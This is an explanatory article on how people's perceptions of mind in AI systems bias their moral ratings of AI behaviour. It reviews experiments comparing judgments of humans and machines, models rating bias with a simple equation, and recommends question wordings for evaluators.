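# How perceptions of mind bias human ratings of AI ethics, and how to correct for them

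## Mind perception and human ratings of AI ethics

Mind perception means attributing mental capacities, such as planning, remembering or feeling pain, to something, whether or not it has them. People do this with each other, babies, dogs, God, companies and machines. Psychologists study it largely because it is tied to moral judgment. The mind people see in something is correlated with how much they blame it and how reluctant they are to hurt it. AI developers and researchers now ask people to rate how ethically AI systems behave, and these ratings may reflect the mind raters think a system has as well as what it did.

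In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues based a story on a résumé-screening algorithm that Amazon built and then scrapped. The screener in the story rates applicants from one to five stars and discriminates against women. Some participants read that the screener was a human-resources specialist, and others that it was an algorithm. Across eight studies, with samples that included British adults and Norwegian technology workers, people felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated, and they were less inclined to hold the company responsible. This seems to be because people attribute less prejudice to software than to a person who makes the same decisions. A company's reputation also improved less when its algorithm, rather than its staff, reduced gender inequality.

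People don't always judge machines more leniently than humans. In *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022) took real incidents in which an AI did something wrong and wrote nearly identical versions with a human culprit. They also found that participants judged the humans more harshly, seeing them as more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy. But *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), reports that people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash, though they blame the human more when a human and a car jointly cause the crash.

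People sometimes judge a human and an AI the same way. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 US adults one of four versions of a story in which a runaway mine train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. Of those who read about a repairman, 71.1% thought it permissible for him to divert the train, and the share was the same for a repair robot. It fell to 61.8% when the story added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. A source label (what researchers tell raters about who or what produced the thing they rate) can therefore make a judgment milder, make it harsher or leave it unchanged, so adding a constant to every score can't correct ratings of AI.

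### Agency and experience

The usual vocabulary for the minds people perceive in things comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Its online survey used thirteen characters, including a baby, an adult man and woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a frog, a family dog, a chimpanzee, God and a robot called Kismet. A respondent chose one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain, and compared the characters on it in all 78 possible pairs, using a five-point scale with "both equally" in the middle. Other surveys used the same format for six personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. The analysis covered 2,399 completed surveys.

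The researchers averaged each character's ratings for each capacity. They then used principal components analysis, a method that reduces many correlated measures to a few, to find capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across characters. Two components explained 96% of the variance. The larger, which the researchers called experience, is the perceived capacity to feel. It accounted for 88% of the variance and covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The other, agency, is the perceived capacity to plan, decide, control oneself and act. It accounted for 8% and covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

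Not every capacity fits clearly under either experience or agency. Gray and colleagues published loadings with the paper, which measure how closely each capacity follows each dimension. Hunger has a loading of 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, and self-control has nearly the reverse. Consciousness has 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, so it could have gone under either heading.

People rated God high on agency and low on experience. *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) summarizes the ratings of robots as "very low on experience and middling on agency". The robot Kismet could read social signals and respond with its gaze, its face and some babbling, so it was very different from a modern chatbot. However, *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports similar ratings for today's language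 models, with moderate perceived agency and minimal perceived experience.

For two of the personal judgments, participants judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a death, and which it would be more painful for them to harm. Across the thirteen characters, deserving punishment correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience, while reluctance to harm correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Gray and colleagues concluded that perceived agency goes with moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong and be responsible for it, while perceived experience goes with the capacity to be wronged.

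The agency half of that claim calls for some caution, because thirteen characters is a small sample for a correlation. Agency also includes morality as one of its seven capacities. The survey described morality as telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing, and ratings of it follow the agency dimension very closely (0.93). A scale that includes moral understanding will probably correlate with judgments of who deserves punishment, regardless of what planning and memory contribute.

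### Three dimensions instead of two

Weisman and colleagues objected that Gray's survey shows how people rank beings, but not which capacities they think belong together, because each respondent judged many characters on one capacity. Weisman's team instead had each participant judge a single character, at first either a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. The capacities fell into three groups, which reappeared in three further studies, including one that covered 21 entities from a stapler to an adult human. "Body" included hunger, pain and fatigue. "Heart" included guilt, pride and embarrassment, and also self-restraint and telling right from wrong. "Mind" included memory, perception and working toward a goal. When the team went back to comparing characters in pairs, experience and agency reappeared, even with the team's own 40 capacities. The two methods seem to measure different things,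 so both structures may be right.

Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also thought agency was too mixed, because it combines planning and self-control with memory and emotion recognition. With a larger pool of items, he found three dimensions: affect, moral and mental regulation, and reality interaction, which includes perceiving, learning, communicating and acting. When he asked people which capacities they would want a robot to have, he found five dimensions, because positive feelings separated from negative ones and moral thinking from social thinking. He reduced the items to a 20-item questionnaire that can be scored on either three or five dimensions.

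| Dimensions | How the question runs | Example capacities |
|---|---|---|
| Experience; agency | Which of these two characters is more capable of…? Five points, "much more this one" at either end | Feeling afraid, feeling hungry; making plans, telling right from wrong |
| Body; heart; mind | How capable is a robot of…? 0 (not at all) to 6 (highly) | Getting hungry, feeling tired; experiencing guilt, telling right from wrong; remembering things, detecting sounds |
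| Affect; moral and mental regulation; reality interaction | "The robot can…" 0 (definitely not true) to 7 (definitely true) | Feeling pain, feeling stress; upholding values, setting goals; seeing, learning |

The number of dimensions in mind perception is still unsettled. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) lists studies that found one, two and three. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, which asked US adults about infants and children, found factors for social connection and for negative affect that have no obvious precedent. It also separated bodily sensation from cognition and control, and some version of that split also appears in Gray's, Weisman's and Malle's results.

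The dispute matters for ratings of AI ethics mostly because it affects which dimension the moral items belong to. Weisman's participants readily granted robots some kinds of experience, such as seeing things and sensing temperatures, but denied them some kinds of agency, such as free will and telling right from wrong. A middling agency score can therefore be an average of high marks for memory and low marks for morality, and the low marks are probably the ones relevant to an ethics rating. Agency and experience are still widely used. For instance, *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) turned Gray's items into statements that people agree or disagree with on a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers can use the same items and also report the moral ones separately without collecting more data.

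### Where the ratings come from

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) showed people answers to moral dilemmas written by humans or by models of the GPT-3.5 family. It scored agreement as 1 if the participant accepted both the verdict and the reasons for it, 0.5 if they accepted only one, and 0 if they accepted neither. Participants agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, regardless of who had actually written them. The models are old, however, and some participants may have guessed "AI" because they disliked the answer. Benchmark makers are aware that people see minds in these systems. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), which introduces a test of moral reasoning, remarks that language models increasingly feel "more like someone than something".

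Some of the results most favorable to AI come from head-to-head comparisons, in which raters pick the better of two answers. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told UAB Reporter (2026) that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of humans, and even to that of the *New York Times* Ethicist column.

Developers keep records of such choices between AI responses, called preference data, to train or rank models. They can use the data to train a reward model, which predicts the response people will prefer, and then adjust the AI system toward responses that the reward model scores highly. Bias in preference data can therefore carry over into the system's behaviour, whereas bias in an evaluation misleads the people who read the result. Chen and Xie list the spread of biases from imperfect human data as a known weakness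 of preference-based training.

None of these ratings establishes what kind of moral ability a system has. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini, May and others, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence, which people tend to confuse. Moral performance is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is the ability to produce them *based on morally relevant considerations*. May's example in UAB Reporter is lying to a spouse, which usually becomes acceptable when the lie protects a surprise party but is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. A system that condemns the ordinary lie has performed well on one question. To show competence, it would also have to change its answer for the party, give the same answer whatever the day, and do so because of the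 morally relevant considerations.

A rater can judge a system's performance from a single answer. To judge its competence, such as whether it "understands" the dilemma, the rater has to guess how it produced the answer, and the easiest basis for that guess is the mind they already attribute to the system. Ratings of competence are therefore more easily influenced by mind perception than ratings of performance, even when both are about the same answer.

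### Perceived-mind bias

A simple equation helps to keep the parts of a rating separate:

rating = quality of the behaviour + effect of perceived mind + rater's leniency + noise

Or, for response *i* and rater *j*:

$$R_{ij} = Q_i + \beta M_{ij} + L_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *Q* is the response's quality on whatever the evaluator wants to measure. *M* is how much mind this rater sees behind this response, and *β* is how many rating points each unit of perceived mind adds or subtracts. *L* is the rater's general tendency to mark high or low, and *ε* is random error. Perceived-mind bias is the part of the rating that is caused by beliefs about the system's mind and is irrelevant to what the evaluator wants to measure. If perceived mind has no bearing on the question, all of *βM* is bias.

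Suppose two chatbots answer the same dilemma, and raters score how sound the advice is from 1 to 7. In this invented example, answer A deserves 5.2 and answer B deserves 5.0, but B uses warm, emotional language, so raters put its perceived experience at 4 and A's at 2. If each point of perceived experience adds 0.2 to the score, A averages 5.2 + 0.4 = 5.6 and B averages 5.0 + 0.8 = 5.8, so the worse answer gets the higher score.

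More raters would make this worse, because leniency and noise average out as the sample grows but the effect of perceived mind does not. Suppose leniency and noise together have a standard deviation of 1.5, and separate groups rate the two answers. With 100 raters in each group, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/100), or about 0.21, so B's lead of 0.2 could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.07 and B leads by about three standard errors. A careful analyst would then report with some confidence that B's advice is better, although it is worse.

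Having one rater compare both answers removes leniency, because *L* is the same on both sides and drops out of the subtraction. What remains is

$$R_{Aj} - R_{Bj} = (Q_A - Q_B) + \beta\,(M_{Aj} - M_{Bj}) + \text{noise}$$

Comparing two answers also removes the effect of perceived mind, but only if the rater perceives the same amount of mind in both. Telling raters that both answers come from an AI doesn't guarantee this, because one answer may contain more mind cues (features that change how much mind people perceive, such as emotional language or a claim to have feelings).

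The equation assumes that perceived mind adds a fixed amount, but it might matter more for bad behaviour than for good. The equation also leaves out what determines *M*, and a thoughtful answer may itself make people see more mind. The effect of a source label is not the same as *βM*, because a label changes other beliefs too. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, many participants explained that the AI was only doing what it was programmed to do, which is partly a belief about its mind and partly a belief about its makers. Raters may also differ in how much mind they see to begin with. Gray and colleagues found that Republicans saw less agency in the robot than Democrats did, but this was one of 234 such comparisons, so it is weak evidence.

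### When perceived mind belongs in the rating

Some ratings should reflect beliefs about a mind. Blame, for example, is a judgment of how far an agent is at fault, given what it knew, intended and could have done. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) summarises the Path Model of Blame, a psychological theory by Malle and others, which starts from whether the agent caused the outcome and did so intentionally. If the outcome was unintentional, blame depends on whether the agent had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* describes intention as involving knowledge of the consequences and a desire for them. People can also blame someone for a harm that they think the person should have foreseen. To answer a question about blame, a rater therefore needs beliefs about the agent's mind, such as what it knew, wanted or should have foreseen.

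The soundness of advice does not depend on whether the adviser has feelings. Suppose someone asks whether to tell a friend that the friend's husband is having an affair, and receives a page of advice. The page may weigh the right things or miss an obvious danger, whether or not the adviser feels compassion. If raters score it higher because they believe the adviser has feelings, the increase is bias. Those beliefs would be relevant if the evaluator had instead asked whether the sympathy expressed on the same page was sincere.

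In the hiring case, Bigman and colleagues asked participants how discriminatory the decision-making was, an item that falls between the two. If "discriminatory" means treating women worse than men, the human and the algorithm should get the same score because they did the same thing. If it means acting out of prejudice, the human should score higher, because people have more reason to suspect a person of prejudice than a program. The item doesn't specify which meaning to use, so a gap between the two scores could be bias or a sensible answer under the second meaning, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

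### What if the raters are right?

One objection is that people who see little mind in an AI system may be correct. If so, it seems odd to call the effect of their belief a bias, and an evaluator who tries to remove that effect might seem to be asking raters to pretend that software has feelings.

People disagree about whether any AI system has feelings, and mind perception research doesn't settle the question, because how much mind people see in a chatbot is not evidence of how much it has. Bonnefon and colleagues state that they take no position on what machines really are when they call them agents or patients. Chella (2026), in *Sentient AI in robots and agents*, treats seeing too much mind in AI and dismissing the possibility too early as symmetrical errors, and proposes keeping two separate profiles for each system, one for the evidence about the system and one for how people perceive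 it.

The better reply, which holds however that dispute is settled, is that an accurate belief can still bias a rating of something else. If a teacher lowers the mark on a geometry proof because the pupil is rude to other children, the mark is wrong even if the pupil really is rude. Similarly, a rater may be right that a chatbot feels nothing and still be wrong to give its sound advice a 4.

The objection still applies to blame. If the hiring algorithm had no prejudice, it should receive a lower blame score than the specialist, and an evaluator who adjusted its score to match the specialist's would be adding an error. The accuracy of the belief matters here because the belief is part of what the rating measures. The evaluator therefore has to decide which judgment the study needs before looking for bias in the answers.

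## Choosing which moral judgment to ask for

Whether people seem harsher on machines or on humans depends partly on what a study asks them. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023), 195 undergraduates read a trolley dilemma in which either a railway worker or an AI program could let a trolley kill five people or divert it so that it killed one. They rated what the agent did on four 100-point sliders. Participants blamed the AI more than the worker (44 against 32) and thought its behaviour less moral (53 against 62), but they didn't rate it as clearly more wrong or less permissible. A study that asked only about blame could therefore conclude that people judge AI more harshly, when a question about wrongness would have shown no clear difference.

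The experiment found a clear gap in blame but not in wrongness, which doesn't prove that the two gaps differ in size. The 12-point gap in blame has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 20 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller gap in wrongness. Other experiments provide stronger evidence that the choice of question matters.

### What a rater needs to know

Malle sorts moral judgments into four classes, from the simplest to the most demanding: evaluations, norm judgments (such as permissibility), wrongness and blame. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to word an advertisement so that families with children won't apply, and the chatbot does it.

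An evaluation rates something as good or bad. A rater needs the text and some idea of its effects to judge whether writing the advertisement was good or bad, but doesn't need to know anything about the chatbot's mind.

To judge whether an act is permissible, the rater compares it with a rule. The chatbot's wishes are still irrelevant, but the rater has to decide whether a chatbot is under the same rules as a letting agent. People can disagree about that even if they agree about the advertisement.

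A judgment of wrongness applies both an evaluation and a norm to something the agent did intentionally, so the rater needs some view of whether the chatbot meant to do what it did. In practice, raters also consider what the agent knew, as an experiment below shows.

Judging blame takes the most information. The rater has to weigh what the agent knew, intended and could have done, as well as how much harm there was and how much the agent contributed to it. If chatbots deserve any blame, one that could have recognised the request as discriminatory deserves more than one that couldn't.

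Character falls outside these four classes, but evaluators often ask about it, such as whether a system is honest or caring. To judge what an agent is like in general, the rater has to guess its motives and assume it would have the same ones in other conversations. One advertisement is very little evidence for that, so the rater will probably rely on what they already think of chatbots, which makes character the question most open to perceived-mind bias.

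To measure how good a system's outputs are, an evaluator should therefore ask for the judgments near the start of Malle's list, which depend least on the system's mind.

### Wrongness and blame

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked about wrongness and blame in the same experiment. Their 513 US participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. The researchers also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether people fell ill or were spared because a rainy season diluted the fertilizer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

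Making Jarvis a robot had no detectable effect on ratings of wrongness (p = 0.758), but it slightly lowered blame ratings. The type of agent accounted for about 4% of the variance in blame after setting aside the other factors, while Jarvis's knowledge accounted for 22%.

Knowledge mattered nearly as much for wrongness, where it accounted for 19%. Participants thought the action wrong if Jarvis knew about the pollution and not wrong if he didn't, although he spread the same fertilizer on the same fields. Wrongness ratings therefore depend partly on what the agent knew, even when the item mentions only the action. If a study compares two systems on wrongness without stating what each one knew, raters will guess, and they may guess differently for the system that sounds cleverer.

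The gap in blame was widest when people fell ill. Oddly, the robot that knew about the pollution got less blame when it harmed people than when the rain saved them. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when someone gets hurt, people look for a human to hold responsible instead of the robot. They also point out that a robot learning from blame would get weaker feedback when it did more harm. I wouldn't rely much on this finding yet, because the difference in blame between the two outcomes was only just significant for the robot that knew (p = 0.047) and not significant for the robot that didn't (p = 0.078).

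On the whole, participants didn't think the robot knew less or wanted the pollution less than the employee did. They could also say that the robot merely "had information" about the pollution, but they used that phrase no more readily for the robot than for the human. So lower blame for a machine doesn't always mean that people see less knowledge or desire in it. Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* reports a related experiment that compared only robots, in which blame ratings again changed but wrongness ratings didn't.

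### Thoughts, feelings and punishment

The size of the gap also depends on whether a study asks what people think of an act or how they feel about it. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making*, compared responses to humans and AI systems that discriminated by education, age or gender. In the education scenario, the moral response to the AI averaged 4.14, against 5.05 for the human. The researchers also scored moral cognition, moral emotion and moral behaviour separately:

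| Education scenario | AI | Human | Gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral cognition | 4.73 | 5.18 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Moral emotion | 4.26 | 5.44 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| Moral behaviour | 4.08 | 5.31 | 1.23 | 0.83 |

The gaps in emotion and behaviour are about twice the gap in cognition, even after dividing by the spread of the scores. Cognition also shows the smallest gap in the age and gender scenarios. People seem to recognise discrimination by an AI fairly well but to be less upset by it.

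This matters for anyone who averages several items into one "moral judgment" score. Using the gaps above, a questionnaire with two cognition items and one emotion item would give an average gap of (0.45 + 0.45 + 1.18)/3, or about 0.69. One with one cognition item and two emotion items would give about 0.94. People would look a third more lenient towards AI on the second questionnaire only because the mix of items had changed.

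Ratings of responsibility can also differ when punishment does not. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could spend points worth money to punish people who had behaved selfishly after taking advice. They held people who had followed a human's advice less responsible than people who had followed an AI's, but punished both equally. A researcher who used punishment to measure responsibility would have missed this difference.

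### The average gap across studies

Single experiments like these can mislead, but a meta-analysis gives some idea of what is typical. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 468 results from 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial partner, such as a chatbot or robot, that performed equally well. Each result compares the two kinds of partner using Hedges' *g*, the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation. A negative value means the artificial partner scored lower.

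| What people judged | *g* | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
| Responsibility | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Trust, as people reported it | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Trust, as people acted on it | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, the responsibility gap would be about three quarters of a point. That is noticeable, but the two sets of scores would overlap a lot. If both follow normal curves of equal width, a randomly chosen person rating the human would give a higher score than a randomly chosen person rating the machine about 64% of the time.

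The competence result is the most worrying for evaluators because people rated the machine as less competent even though it performed as well as the human. Appearance probably explains some of this gap, which was −0.61 when the human and the machine looked different and −0.17, with an interval that includes zero, when they looked the same. The gap was also smaller for virtual agents (−0.23) than for physical robots (−0.67), so for text chatbots it is probably toward the smaller end of this range.

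Trust ratings showed no clear gap between human and machine advisers, so trust is a poor substitute for the other questions. A person may rely on a machine as readily as on a human while thinking it less competent and less responsible. An evaluator who asks "Would you trust this adviser?" and finds no difference can't assume that a question about competence would also show none.

The responsibility gap also varied greatly with the setting. It was −0.63 in nine online studies, where participants imagined the interaction, and −0.19 in three laboratory studies, where they interacted with a partner in real time. With only three laboratory studies, the interval runs from −0.59 to 0.21, so the true laboratory gap could be almost as large as the online one. Every online study was hypothetical and every laboratory study was live, so we can't tell whether the laboratory or the live interaction made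 the difference.

Some evidence suggests that live interaction matters. When people judged qualities such as a partner's rapport and empathy, the gap was −0.71 in five hypothetical studies and 0.08 in twelve live ones. Most experiments on moral judgments of AI use written stories, so they may exaggerate how differently people would judge a chatbot they had just talked to.

The averages can't serve as corrections because most of the variation between results (about 95% for agency and 82% for responsibility) reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. None of the 23 kinds of response that Zhou and colleagues analysed is a judgment of wrongness or permissibility, so for those judgments we have to rely on individual experiments.

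### Experiments that disagree

Some of those experiments find no difference between humans and machines at all. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies in which a human and a machine both acted autonomously and contributed to a harmful outcome, in driving, medicine or the military. People blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, and they did so to the same extent for humans and machines. Here are the main results together:

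| Experiment | Story and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, trolley | Divert a trolley or not; 195 students | Blame and wrongness | More blame for AI (44 against 32), no clear difference in wrongness |
| The same, footbridge | Push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley, or not; 194 students | Morality, permissibility, wrongness and blame | No clear difference on any of them |
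| Hu and colleagues | Discrimination by education, age or gender | Moral response | Weaker for AI (4.14 against 5.05 for education) |
| Stuart and Kneer | Polluting fertilizer; 513 US adults | Wrongness and blame | No clear difference in wrongness, somewhat less blame for the robot |
| Meier and colleagues | Human and machine both contribute to harm; 628 people in three studies | Blame | Followed the norm violation, whoever committed it |
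| Chen and Xie | Divert a mine train or not; 1,002 US adults | Permissibility | 71.1% for both repairman and robot, 61.8% for a robot whose programmers the story mentions |

Chen and Xie found identical percentages, but with roughly 250 people in each group, their result is compatible with a true difference of up to about eight percentage points in either direction. Sampling error can't explain, however, why some clear gaps favour the machine and others the human. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes the evidence as mixed and strongly dependent on context, which is fair but too general to help someone design a study. Three features of the context could account for much of the disagreement.

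#### Dilemmas and plain violations

When an agent does something plainly wrong, people often judge a machine more mildly than a human. They did so in Hu's discrimination scenarios, in the hiring experiments by Bigman and colleagues, and in the real incidents that Wilson and colleagues used. In dilemmas, where every option has a serious downside, people tend to judge the machine at least as harshly as the human.

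A plausible reason is that a person's discrimination looks worse because of the prejudice behind it, whereas in a dilemma nobody needs to have a bad motive, and people can sympathise with a human who had to make a terrible choice. Chen and Xie report that Malle and colleagues found this sympathy for humans but not for robots. Participants' emotions also differ in the expected direction. Hu's participants had weaker moral emotions about the AI than about the human, but in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025), participants felt more anger and less sympathy towards the AI than towards the human.

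In a dilemma, the gap may also depend on what the agent chooses. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz used a case in which acting sacrifices one person to save four. People blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed a human more for acting. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) found that people in both Japan and the United States put greater blame on robots that failed to intervene.

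*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) found a similar result for advice about a dilemma. Robots that advised doing nothing averaged a blame score of 5.26, compared with 3.39 for humans who gave the same advice. When the advice was to act, robots averaged 4.16 and humans 3.30. The evidence that people blamed robot advisers more overall was very strong, but the evidence on whether the gap depended on the advice was inconclusive.

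The explanation has exceptions among both norm violations and dilemmas, though. Meier's participants judged norm violations but weren't milder towards machines, and the footbridge dilemma produced no gap. In the student trolley experiment, participants blamed the AI more whether or not it diverted the trolley, which differs from what Malle and Scheutz found.

That trolley result is uncertain. When another 236 students judged both the trolley and the footbridge cases, their blame ratings for the human and the AI did not differ overall (p = 0.982). Their permissibility ratings for the trolley case did differ, at 50 for the AI and 59 for the human, although the original experiment had found no such difference. The researchers suggest that pushing a man off a bridge provokes such strong emotion that people stop caring who did it, but they call this speculation.

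#### Autonomy

Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to human standards when they see the machines as autonomous. This would explain why Stuart and Kneer found so little difference, since their robot made its own decisions. It would also explain why people judge a hiring algorithm less harshly, since it looks more like a tool that someone is using.

Chen and Xie found that mentioning the engineers who programmed the robot made participants stricter. If people excuse a tool because it only follows instructions, it should have made them more lenient. The size of the effect is very uncertain, as the 95% interval for the drop in permissibility runs from roughly 1 to 17 percentage points. The researchers offer two reasons for the effect. Programming a robot to sacrifice someone turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, and some people may object to giving a machine such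 a decision at all.

Participants' explanations give some support to the second reason. Objections that robots lack moral agency made up 7.6% of the main themes when the story didn't mention programmers and 12.4% when it did. However, an AI model coded the explanations by theme, and the researchers treat this analysis as exploratory.

These results can be reconciled if a machine's autonomy affects judgments of blame and permissibility differently. Mentioning the programmers might shift blame from the robot to the company while making the act seem less permissible, because it is now a policy. That's only a guess, since none of these experiments varied autonomy by itself and asked about both blame and permissibility.

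#### Wording

Even two questions that sound alike can get different answers. Chen and Xie asked 1,002 participants whether it was *permissible* to divert the train and whether the agent *should* do it. Thirteen percent gave different answers to the two questions, with 89 saying that the agent should do it although it was impermissible and 43 saying that it was permissible but shouldn't happen. The programmed robot also scored 9.3 points lower than the repairman on permissibility (p = 0.027), but only 4.8 points lower on "should" (p = 0.233).

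A more serious problem is that raters asked about an act can answer based on who they think should be making the decision. Dong and colleagues measured the "permissibility of the decision-maker" on a five-point scale. In their first experiment, with 254 people, the AI averaged 2.72 and the human driver 3.52. A reader could take this to mean that people think the same manoeuvre is worse when an AI performs it.

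But participants gave some of these ratings before they knew what the driver or the AI had done. In the second experiment, where the choice was between the driver and two pedestrians, the AI scored 2.27 and the human 4.00 before participants learned the decision, and 2.65 and 3.50 afterward. The gap was about twice as large when there was no act to judge, so much of it must be a preference about who should decide. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found the same preference for driving, legal, medical and military decisions. This preference is worth measuring, but it isn't a judgment of how well the machine decided.

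Wording can also affect these judgments. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* first found that people held a human more responsible when an action had bad consequences than when it had good ones. After the researchers removed language about mental states from the stories and clarified the question about moral responsibility, participants attributed more intention and praise for good consequences than for bad ones, to humans and robots alike. Because the researchers changed the stories and the question together, we can't tell which change caused the difference.

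Of the three explanations, wording has the most direct evidence, because several experiments asked different questions about the same story and found different gaps between ratings of AI and humans. But wording can't explain everything. The students and Stuart and Kneer's participants all answered a plain question about blame, yet the students blamed the AI more than the human, while Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed the robot less. And Wilson and colleagues did find a difference in wrongness. A better question can reduce perceived-mind bias, but the evaluator still has to measure any bias that remains.

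### Matching the question to the purpose

It is safest to choose the question based on the decision the ratings will inform. A developer choosing between two models usually wants to know which gives better advice, and can ask raters that without mentioning blame, character or understanding. A company investigating an accident may need to know whom the public blames, and should then ask about the system, the developer and the user separately. Meier and colleagues found that blaming one agent more led people to blame the other less, so a low blame score for the system may only mean that the rater blamed the developer or user instead.

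Moral blame also differs from financial responsibility, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* points out. Someone may think that a chatbot did wrong and that its developer should pay. A question such as "Who is responsible?" could mean who is to blame, who should pay, or who caused the harm.

The comparison also has to involve the same act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants judged an AI more severely than its user and thought it better able to foresee the harm (68 against 38). But the user had only set an innocent goal, and the AI had chosen a harmful way to reach it. Judging the AI more severely is sensible here, so we can't infer from it whether people are biased against machines.

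Raters who object to machines making moral decisions need a way to say so. If the only item is "Was this acceptable?", they may express the objection by giving a good reply a low score. A separate item about who should decide lets them state it directly, and the evaluator can then check whether the objection also lowers their ratings of the replies.

The table below suggests a starting wording for each purpose. Researchers should run a pilot study in which they ask some raters to explain what they took each question to mean.

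| Purpose | Judgment to ask for | Sample wording | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the quality of replies | Evaluation | "How good or bad is this advice for the person who asked?" | How warm or likeable does the adviser seem? |
| Check replies against a rule | Permissibility of the act | "Does this reply break the rule above?" | Should a machine be answering this at all? |
| Review something a system did | Wrongness, with its knowledge stated | "The system had the patient's allergy on file. How wrong was it to recommend this drug?" | How badly did things turn out? |
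| Learn whom people fault | Blame, for each party separately | "How much blame, if any, does the system deserve? The developer? The user?" | Who should pay? |
| Decide on compensation | Financial responsibility | "Who should pay for the damage?" | Who behaved worst? |
| Decide whether to use AI for a task | Preferred decision-maker | "Who should make this decision: a doctor, an AI system, or a doctor with advice from one?" | How good are the AI's decisions? |
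| Describe how a system tends to behave | Character, after many replies | "Based on these 20 replies, how often would you expect this system to mislead a user?" | What do I think of chatbots in general? |
| Test moral competence | Evaluation of paired cases, compared with the system's answers | "Only this one fact has changed. Should the advice change?" | Does the system really understand? |

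## Which perceived capacities change the judgment

People may think that a chatbot plans well but feels nothing, or that it is clever but doesn't care about anyone. An evaluator who wants to reduce perceived-mind bias needs to know which of these beliefs affect moral judgments.

Researchers have used both surveys and randomised experiments to study which perceived capacities change ethical judgments of AI. In a survey, they ask how much mind people see in a system and check whether those who see more also judge it differently. In a randomised experiment, they describe the same system differently to different groups, so any reliable difference between the groups' judgments must come from the descriptions. Surveys can cover many real products, but they can't establish causation. Someone who blames a chatbot may see more mind in it because of the blame, or may give high ratings to everything.

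### How much mind people see in current systems

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 US adults about 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, from a plate to an adult human. Each person rated a random half of the 26 from 0 to 100, each shown with a picture and a two-sentence description. The agency questions were about making plans and exercising self-control, and the experience questions were about feeling pain and pleasure. The moral agency questions were about how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome.

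| | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 22 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 39 (Cicero, which plays the strategy game Diplomacy) | 94 |
| Experience | 5 (Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner) | 17 (Jennie) | 97 |
| Moral agency | 23 (Roomba) | 55 (a self-driving Tesla) | 94 |

Participants rated ChatGPT near the middle of the AI systems on agency and statistically indistinguishable from a rock on experience. Yet they gave it about as much moral agency as a cat, and they gave the Tesla about as much as a chimpanzee.

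People who have just read a chatbot's answers may see more mind in it. Ladak and colleagues cite work by Jacobs and others in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after reading its replies to three short prompts. Raters in an evaluation usually read many more replies than that.

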